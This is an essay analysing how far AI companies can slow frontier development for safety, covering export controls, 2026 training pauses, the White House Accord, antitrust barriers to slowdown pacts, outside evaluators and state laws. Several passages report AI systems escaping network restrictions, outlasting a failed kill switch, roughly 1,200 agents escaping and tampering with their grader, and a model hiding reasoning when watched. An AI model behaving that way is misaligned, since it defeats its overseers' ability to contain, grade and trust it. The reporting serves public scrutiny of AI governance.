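The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Amodei has long defended the restrictions as a way to gain time for safety work. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he imagined a two-year American lead of which developers might spend six months making their systems safe, though he acknowledged that the plan might be futile. If developers spent the same quarter of the seven-month average lead on Epoch AI's index, they would have less than two months for safety work.

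Anthropic argues that the lead could grow. In one of its scenarios for 2028, the United States stops chip smuggling, blocks Chinese access to American chips in foreign data centres and cracks down on distillation. American models would then be 12 to 24 months ahead, according to The Decoder. A developer that used a quarter of that lead for safety work would have three to six months.

Some evidence suggests that the controls slow Chinese developers. Chan cites them, along with limited capital, as a reason Chinese laboratories lack computing power. When DeepSeek came close to American models at lower cost, some observers concluded that the controls had failed. Amodei disagreed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He expected companies to spend any savings from efficiency on training still better models, so the company with more chips would stay ahead.

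But the broad controls date from October 2022, and the gap is still only months. It might have been smaller without them, but nobody can observe that. Smuggling and foreign data centres also weaken the controls, and Anthropic wants to close off both routes.

Another objection is that a government that imposes controls in order to win has little reason to let companies use up their lead on safety. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American policy came to combine slowing China with helping American companies reach artificial general intelligence first. Freedom Bunker reports that President Trump dismissed the call for pacing in September 2026 with the words "whoever wins AI, wins".

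The most serious limit of chip controls is that they don't give any American company a lead over the others. If the United States were two years ahead of China, Anthropic could still be only weeks ahead of OpenAI or Google, and it could not safely use the other 23 months unless they slowed down too. Export controls can therefore let a group of companies under a common rule take on a larger alignment tax, but they do little for one company acting alone.

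### What developers gave up in 2026

Anthropic's longest delay was holding back the public release of its Mythos-class models for about four months. During that time, it offered them only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence, while it built stronger safeguards against misuse. Constantin reports that Amodei told a critic the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic has given no figure for the lost revenue. Safety may not have been the only motive. Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* asked at the time whether talk of danger was marketing, or a cover for having too little computing power to serve the public.

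A company can also keep using a model that it withholds from customers. In August, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding, autonomous work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic said it had never intended to release this version. In the formula, a company that does this may have an r close to 1. It loses sales, but its research continues, and rivals can't distil the model without access to it.

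OpenAI slowed its research, but the effect on its products was small. According to OpenAI, the two-week pause it announced in August included some training for its upcoming model Astra, and only smaller-scale work resumed at first, under stricter controls. GPT-6 Astra, built on the company's largest training run so far, came out at the beginning of September, initially for a limited set of organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

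Anthropic did not join the August pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it had just published a 186-page report concluding that its models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in the report. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that as OpenAI prepared to restrict Astra's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, Anthropic updated its Fable and Mythos models to address complaints about cost, data sharing and excessive refusals. Neither company has published figures showing that customers switched.

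OpenAI's second pause lasted from September 20 to October 1. OpenAI reported that the pause began after a model in training got around its network restrictions and gained limited internet access. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), an automated kill switch also failed on September 20, and a model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

An eleven-day halt takes up about an eighth of a three-month lead. But the halt did not stop OpenAI from selling finished models. According to Freedom Bunker, OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol around September 22, in the middle of the halt, minutes after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5.

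Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost more, because OpenAI had already paid to train it and had planned to release it in October. OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In the meantime, Google released the first of four Gemini 4 models, which came out between mid-October and November 18, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Rivals had an opening, but they had presumably been working on these models long before OpenAI's decision, so the releases do not show how much they gained from it.

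OpenAI postponed its stock market listing to 2027, citing safety concerns, according to KNBA's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Anthropic listed in November and raised $81.3 billion. That may be the largest advantage either company gained over the other in 2026, though OpenAI may have had other reasons for the delay. Caution can also benefit a company. In *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies' warnings seemed meant to win public favour and help set the terms of their own oversight.

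The US Defense Department cut its use of Claude after Anthropic refused its terms on safety grounds. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* (2026). The dispute was about how customers may use a model, not alignment, but it shows how quickly a competitor can take business that a more cautious company turns down.

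Anthropic postponed pre-training by six weeks, from November to January, its largest known sacrifice of development time. Amodei called the delay "very substantial". It would use up half of a three-month lead if all progress stopped, but other work continued. Critics suspect that the company missed its schedule and then presented the delay as restraint. Its share prospectus had described a delay of more than a month in October as protection against theft of model weights. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Amodei's essay adds better alignment as a purpose. The two aims are compatible, though preventing theft also protects the company's lead.

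A smaller measure gives a clearer idea of how much delay Anthropic thinks it can accept. The company now waits 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help with research on later models. It wants Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long.

At the end of November, it was unclear how much more the companies would hold back. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Many employees no longer believed that their companies could safely release the strongest internal models. Some wanted to reserve future models for internal use, others wanted to stop training new ones, and some feared that executives would put profit first. Both companies said that safety might slow them down. Reserving models for internal use would give up a lot of revenue but might not slow research at all, and Anthropic's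 spokesperson acknowledged that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some companies' safety rules depend partly on what their competitors do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework says the company may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the decision publicly and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

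Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it removed its promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out which safeguards its models need. Axios reports that Anthropic justified this by pointing to what happens if only one developer pauses. The February version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still provides for delaying dangerous development, but only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.

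This condition follows the logic of the lead formula, since a developer with no lead has none to give up for safety. But the company judges whether its own lead is significant. When analysts can't agree on who is in front, and the record can change hands in 16 days, a company can nearly always justify deciding that it isn't far enough ahead. Such a promise would be stronger if it specified how to measure the lead and let an outsider do the measuring.

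### Will a developer that raced for a lead spend it?

The main objection to relying on a lead is that the companies most likely to gain one are the least likely to give it up. A company gets ahead by hiring ambitious researchers, raising money from investors who expect growth, and releasing models often, all of which make it harder to slow down. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports a similar worry from Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He argued that even a careful company could feel pressure to accept more risk to avoid falling behind, though he did not believe that Anthropic was cutting corners.

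The companies' own statements support the objection. The Center for AI Safety reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned about losing control of AI, yet says the company is pursuing self-improving AI as "the only way to remain at the frontier". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI accused Anthropic of mainly wanting to win the race. His evidence included a $500 billion order for computing and Claude's growing role in the company's research, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026).

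The objection is wrong if taken literally, because Anthropic and OpenAI both gave up time in 2026 that they could have used to compete. But they gave up little of that time by slowing development. The stated pauses in training lasted between 11 days and about six weeks, and OpenAI's followed containment failures that it could hardly ignore. The four-month delay to Mythos was longer, but it held up sales, not development. Nothing in this record shows that a company would use up its whole lead, or let a rival pass it, because of a risk that had not yet caused an incident.

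Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that Amodei does not explain why Anthropic would find this out in time, or why it would then stop. METR or another embedded evaluator might help Anthropic find out in time, but it could not make the company stop unless the company had agreed in advance to act on its findings.

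A lead also has a drawback that the formula leaves out. Amodei concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead speeds up the whole field. As an invented example, suppose other companies would build dangerous AI in month 30 if a careful newcomer stayed out of the race. If the newcomer joins, it reaches that point in month 20, and the added competition brings its rivals there in month 26. If it then stops for six months, it gains six months of safety work with a very capable model, but the world loses four months of preparation. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how valuable the later months are compared with the earlier ones. Amodei thinks the later months are worth far more, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Someone who thinks that laws and institutions need the earlier months might prefer that the newcomer stay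 out.

A developer also needs to have its lead at the right time. In Cotton-Barratt's account, the alignment tax peaks for a limited period, and a developer that is ahead before the peak may have lost its lead by the time it needs to slow down. Even if a developer uses its whole lead at the peak, its competitors can continue. In Gan's model, one lab slowing down alone brings only about a quarter of the safety gained when all three slow down.

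## Can AI companies agree to slow down together?

A company that slows down alone can use up only its lead over its nearest rival. If that rival slows down too, both can use up their lead over the strongest developer outside the agreement. Suppose the best American company is three months ahead of the next one and seven months ahead of the best Chinese developer (seven months is the average gap on Epoch AI's index). If it slows to half speed alone, it loses first place after six months. If every American company slows to half speed, the Chinese developer takes 14 months to catch up with the leader. But if one strong American company stays out, the leader can again use up only its lead over that company.

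Amodei warns that Chinese projects will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than their lead (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). He wants an extra year or two, but by his own estimate of that lead, an agreement among all American developers would provide at most about a year unless Chinese companies that copy American models also slowed down.

By early December 2026, the leading companies had agreed to outside audits, and the heads of four of them had endorsed a slower pace in principle, but the companies had not agreed on any limit.

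### From an open letter to an accord

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no laboratory paused. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, the antitrust researcher Nicholas Felstead (2026) explains that no company could be confident the others would follow.

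Felstead reports that the Anthropic Institute published an essay in June 2026 on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build its own successors. The institute wrote that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It also wrote that a credible pause would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries, and rules on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

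At the end of July, senior staff at AI laboratories published a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, about the pressure on each company not to slow down alone. The signatories could mean different things by "pacing". In a post archived by The Code, Amodei explained that Anthropic's preferred version of pacing would restrain only the very best models and let companies that are catching up continue.

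Amodei's own essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, followed on September 12. In it he gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down, which in 2023 he had thought made little sense. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 AI agents escaped and hundreds of them took part in the attack. The agents also exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to tamper with the system grading them. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a swarm that was more capable but no better aligned could take over the entire internet.

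He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order. First, each frontier company would give embedded evaluators permanent access to its systems, which Anthropic committed to doing without waiting for anyone else. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

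Only the agreement among companies would directly limit their pace. Holland & Knight suggests the agreement could use checkpoints. For example, once a model could exploit software vulnerabilities at a certain success rate, it would have to pass specified alignment tests before its developer could develop or deploy it further. Amodei also suggested limits on the computing power used for training, how companies structure their training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI.

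Three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now includes the AI developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details still needed work.

The three had not clearly endorsed the same thing. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Anthropic had done roughly that with Mythos. Fladgate reports that Musk also wanted competitors to test one another's models before release. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed with the whole approach, arguing that companies already have strong incentives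 to move at a safe pace.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their appeal was an attempt to capture their regulators. Both companies paused or postponed some training in the following months, but each chose its own dates and neither required the other to do the same.

On September 18, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the September 12 exchange was an illegal agreement. Trump described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". But after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra later that month, he and the Speaker of the House called the heads of the labs to a meeting at the White House.

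The meeting on September 29 produced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for artificial intelligence. Trump signed it with Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of controls and audits:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether they break into systems they should not enter.
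2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Trump called the one-page Accord "morally binding". It contains no penalties, and it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signatories did not choose a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. They agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and acknowledged that turning the commitments into law might make sense later. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters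 the Accord was only "a start", while Sacks celebrated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

The companies took another two months to set dates. On December 3 they told the administration that they would form the internal teams and hire the outside auditors by December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to have their board committees review compliance by then.

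In November, ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral, joined six governments in a second voluntary pledge, the Paris call for AI safety and security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. Google and Meta did not sign, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

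### Why the Accord leaves the race as it was

A company can comply with all four layers of the Accord and still double its pace, so Gan expects the race to continue unchecked. In Gan's model, safety duties that don't limit speed even encourage companies to go faster.

The duty to fix problems could slow a company down if its board decided that training must stop until engineers had corrected a fault. But each board makes that decision alone, knowing that a rival's board may be more lenient. If a company stops to fix a problem that its competitors have missed or chosen to tolerate, it alone is delayed. The Accord may therefore help with cheap safeguards, such as better monitoring, but do little to increase the alignment tax that companies can afford.

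The Accord also does little to build trust between rivals. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can sustain a slower pace only if each soon notices when another speeds up. Under the Accord, each company's auditors report to its own board, so Google learns only what OpenAI chooses to share about its unreleased models. The regular meetings on standards could eventually lead companies to exchange this information, but the law makes it risky for competitors to discuss how fast they will develop their products.

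### Why a pact on pace may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Because it applies only to agreements, a company can decide by itself to delay a model without violating it, but promising a competitor to delay one could be illegal.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, including agreements to restrict output, as illegal *per se*, without considering any justification. Oil producers who agree to pump less raise prices for their customers, and AI companies that agree to develop or release better models later similarly give customers less than competition would have. Felstead concludes that a court could treat a coordinated pause as an output restriction and strike it down without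 considering whether it prevented a catastrophe.

Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count in the companies' favour. A society of professional engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, because Congress had already decided that competition is good for customers. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, since the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who never bought anything from them. But to test this, a company's lawyers would have to advise it to spend years in court.

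The plaintiffs in the September suit rely on the same principle, arguing that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The plaintiffs, who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other subscribers nationwide, say a slowdown would reduce the value of what they buy.

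The plaintiffs' difficulty is proving that an agreement exists. The coordination they describe took place largely in public, through an essay and a few short posts. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that parallel behaviour by competitors is not enough to support a claim that they agreed. Publicly endorsing a rival's proposal goes somewhat further than parallel behaviour, but the posts set no date, limit or penalty, and the companies kept releasing new models. No court appears to have ruled in the suit by early December.

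A more detailed pact would be easier to attack. Felstead discusses a scheme by the governance researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. Everyone resumes once the developer has dealt with the danger and models meet agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how the companies commit themselves:

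| Form of the pause | Why a rival would stop | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Public pressure | Low |
| Each company signs a contract with the same auditor | The auditor's finding | Intermediate, since one company's failed test still restricts another's output |
| The companies sign a pact with one another | A promise to competitors | High, and possibly illegal *per se* |
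| A statute requires the pause | A legal duty | Mostly disappears |

Firm commitments, duties to notify, verification and consequences for cheating would make a pact effective, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had formed a cartel. Without government help, companies can therefore have a vague understanding that is fairly safe in court but easy to abandon, or a firm agreement that may be void.

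### What a waiver would change

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, first passed in 1984, limits antitrust liability for joint ventures in research and production. Courts must judge these ventures under the rule of reason, and if the participants notify the federal antitrust agencies, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages instead of the usual three times that amount. Two laboratories that jointly developed a test for deception or shared the cost of interpretability research could probably use this protection.

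The Act probably would not protect an agreement on the pace of AI development, because it does not cover agreements that restrict what participants research outside the venture, except as needed to keep one another's secrets. It protects organisations that develop technical standards, but not the companies that take part in them. Holland & Knight calls this protection only partial, and recommends that companies involve the government and consider asking for a new safe harbour, a legal exemption for conduct that meets set conditions.

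The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could help most quickly. In an earlier article for Lawfare, Felstead proposed that they issue guidance promising to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The two agencies have since opened a public inquiry into collaboration between competitors. But such guidance would not bind courts, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs like those who brought the September suit. Only Congress could reliably protect a pact from such suits, by passing a safe harbour or ordering the slowdown itself.

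Amodei asked the government to mediate between the companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to start giving the public confidence, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026).

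Altman's and Amodei's positions are largely compatible because they apply to different measures. Altman is right that OpenAI can admit evaluators, publish test results and delay its own models without asking anyone. If OpenAI wanted Google and Anthropic to accept the same ceiling on training, it would face the legal problem that Amodei described. An exemption may therefore be essential for the larger alignment tax that the companies could bear only together, though they don't need one for the steps that each can manage alone.

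The government was not eager to grant an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation, and compared this to "moat digging". Felstead shares some of this concern and wants any safe harbour to be narrow, with conditions that stop companies from using safety talks to fix prices or divide up customers.

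### A standards body without government oversight

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a body to set industry standards before Amodei's essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies first wanted federal oversight, but went ahead without it after a White House draft order failed to win enough support within the administration. 李 (2026) adds in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that Zuckerberg and Huang had opposed the order, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

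The new body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, certify auditors and specify how companies should carry out their existing promises. Its founders had not decided who could join or whether it would run tests itself. They expected to leave Meta and many open-weight developers out of the first round of assessments, although the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. There was no public sign of a launch by early December.

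The companies' model for the AI body is FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. But the law requires most brokers to join FINRA, a federal agency supervises it, and it can fine its members or expel them from the business. The companies have not set out any comparable powers for the AI body. Without them, a developer that disliked a burdensome standard could leave, and the remaining members would have no more reason to follow it than a company has to slow down alone. The body would be most useful for standards that are easy to meet, or as an existing organisation that a later law could give real authority.

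### How could rivals check one another?

An agreement to slow AI development needs to limit something that its members can measure. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares such an agreement with arms control. The 1963 nuclear test treaty banned explosions in the atmosphere, which other countries could detect, but not underground ones, which they could not. Later treaties limited missiles that satellites could count. Nobody can measure the rate of AI self-improvement in this way, because a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

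The companies could limit inputs instead, such as the computing power used for a training run. But Amodei concedes that companies might get around such limits. A developer that finds a training method twice as efficient can double its progress without exceeding its allowance. A limit on capability avoids this problem, but the companies must agree on how to measure capability. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier.

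Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that in November OpenAI proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pre-training, where lower is better. OpenAI published how its own models had improved and asked other companies to do the same. A single number would be easy to report and compare if every company used the same test text. But it would not measure improvements from later reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress in coding and autonomous work. A company bound only by a limit on perplexity could put its effort into reinforcement learning instead.

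Each measure has gaps, so someone has to look inside the companies. Embedded evaluators would check whether a company follows its stated practices in training, deployment and security, "at the level of nuts and bolts", as Amodei puts it in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. They would also report incidents and examine how the company trains its models, instead of testing only the finished product. If a pact limited training runs, they could compare the company's computing records with the limit during a run, then tell its rivals only whether it had complied, without revealing its methods.

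How much access the companies have granted since September is hard to establish. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, a critical article in The American Conservative, reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. The fee does not show whether Accenture's staff can inspect a training run in progress or publish their findings without permission. The Accord requires less than Amodei and Altman promised. A company can satisfy it with an auditor who visits occasionally to assess its controls, and on December 3 the signatories gave themselves until the end of the year to hire one.

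Giving outside evaluators access to a model also achieves little if they have no authority over its release. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that when outsiders tested OpenAI's Astra, about half the time the model detected that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. An embedded evaluator would have had more to examine, but under a voluntary arrangement the company would still have decided whether to release the model.

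### Who would be watching whom?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) argues that self-regulation will fail even if Amodei is sincere. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He expects evaluators without that backing to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

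Pay is one reason it is hard to keep evaluators independent. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the company's staff earn, they will eventually apply to work there. If the company pays them as much as its own staff, they depend on it for their income. A contract worth $1 billion may solve the problem of low pay, but it makes the dependence worse, since Accenture has a great deal to lose if Anthropic doesn't renew.

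METR says it takes no money from AI companies, so it is less exposed to this pressure. But The American Conservative points out that one of its funders is Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. A rival might therefore not accept METR's word that Anthropic had kept to a limit, even though such ties do not show that METR's judgements are biased. A pact depends on rivals accepting those judgements. Companies could reduce the problem by paying into a common fund and letting someone else choose and assign the evaluators. Congress could go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports on a draft bill that would put government evaluators inside the companies.

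The American Conservative argues that a successful pact would create a cartel that protects Anthropic and OpenAI from smaller competitors and open models. Amodei answers that his version restrains only the best models, so it helps companies that are catching up. This is a good answer to the charge of favouring incumbents, but letting the followers continue weakens the pact, because they would use the slowdown to close the gap. The leaders would then have to bring them into the agreement or speed up again. In Gan's model, having more companies at the frontier makes the race faster.

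Trump asked why the leaders of an industry would seek rules that, if strongly applied, would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". The New Indian Express recalls an answer the economist George Stigler gave about 50 years earlier, that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. That suspicion is reasonable, and more so for a private pact than for a law, because the companies would write the terms themselves. The plaintiffs make a similar point. They object to private companies deciding the matter among themselves, but not to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption.

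Trump's larger objection is that a slowdown would let China win the AI race. Chinese state media see the same proposal as an attack on China. The *Global Times*, as quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called Amodei's essay an attempt to preserve American dominance through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The charge has some basis, since Amodei wants tighter controls on chips and distillation alongside the slowdown. Those controls might help an agreement among American companies last longer, but they also give Chinese developers less reason to restrain themselves.

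## Can law make every developer bear the same cost?

A statute can bind companies that would never sign a pact, and it removes most of the antitrust risk they face if they slow down together. When every developer must run the same tests or wait the same three months, careful developers don't fall behind others covered by the law. How large an alignment tax developers can bear under a law depends on what it can force them to give up. The American state laws passed so far demand very little, mainly documents, while federal proposals go as far as a ban.

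| Legal instrument, from small tax to large | What a frontier developer gives up | Where it exists or who proposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Staff time and some secrecy | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act |
| Independent audits | Fees, and access for outsiders | Illinois's SB 315, from 2028 |
| Liability | Damages, up to the value of the company | Existing tort law |
| Approval before release | Weeks or months of sales | The US export controls of June 2026, in effect |
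| Cap on assessed risk | Any model it cannot show to be safe | Amodei's essay of November 2026 |
| Limits on capability research | Months or years of progress | Amodei's essay, in a mild form; the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in an extreme one |

### Disclosure and audits

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and send the state summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. Each violation can cost up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The act has the same revenue threshold, gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and sets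 fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

These laws make it riskier to break a promise quietly. A developer that ignores its published framework breaks the law, and SB 53 protects employees who report it. But each developer writes its own framework and can change it. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect. The law did not prevent this because it only requires a company to publish and justify a material change.

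The fines are also tiny compared with the cost of training a model. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, guessed that training GPT-6 would cost $25–75 billion. A $1 million fine is at most 0.004% of that.

Amodei supported these laws mainly as a way to gather evidence. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly how the risks would appear, so detailed rules might have created pointless work while missing the real dangers. By the time he wrote the essay, he thought the dangers were clear enough for binding rules.

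Disclosure only produces evidence if companies report honestly. Mowshowitz values the risk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI publish, because they often contain facts that embarrass the companies. But he doesn't know how to write a reporting duty that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one document to comply with SB 53 and keeps a separate one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, "for real".

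Audits are a partial remedy. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. An auditor can catch a company that breaks its commitments, but has little to check if the company has promised little. Trade secrets also limit what outsiders learn. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that when METR found that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed, Anthropic withheld much of the evidence from the public for commercial reasons.

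The European Union's AI Act requires more. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses a systemic risk. The developer must test such a model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with revenue of $50 billion could owe $1.5 billion. The Commission can also demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a model.

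A code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, goes further. Signatories promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. This resembles a cap on risk and could require a very long delay. But each company defines "acceptable" for itself, so a developer under pressure from rivals could loosen its definition.

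### Liability

Tort law, which lets injured people sue whoever harmed them, already applies to AI companies. It doesn't need a regulator who understands the model, and a company that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it. Tort law works best for harms that are large enough to be worth suing over and small enough that the company can pay for them.

If a company worth $1 trillion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $10 billion, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the danger. If the disaster disabled the courts, the company would pay nothing.

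Requiring fault also limits what liability can do. Amodei wants companies to pay when they fail to take reasonable care, which is roughly how negligence law works now. Courts often judge reasonable care partly by what others in the industry do. If every developer skips a costly test, skipping it may look reasonable, so liability can preserve the low standard that a race produces.

Amodei argues that liability is not enough by itself and that complying with a new AI law shouldn't shield companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. Liability is still useful alongside regulation because it covers dangers the regulator did not think of.

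### Approval before release

A government that can block releases can keep a developer from earning revenue on a model until it meets the government's standards. The United States came close to such a system in 2026 without passing a law.

On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order directed national security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities and to design a framework for developers to volunteer unreleased models for assessment. The LessWrong post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier* reports that the order allowed 30 days for review before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The order also stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing.

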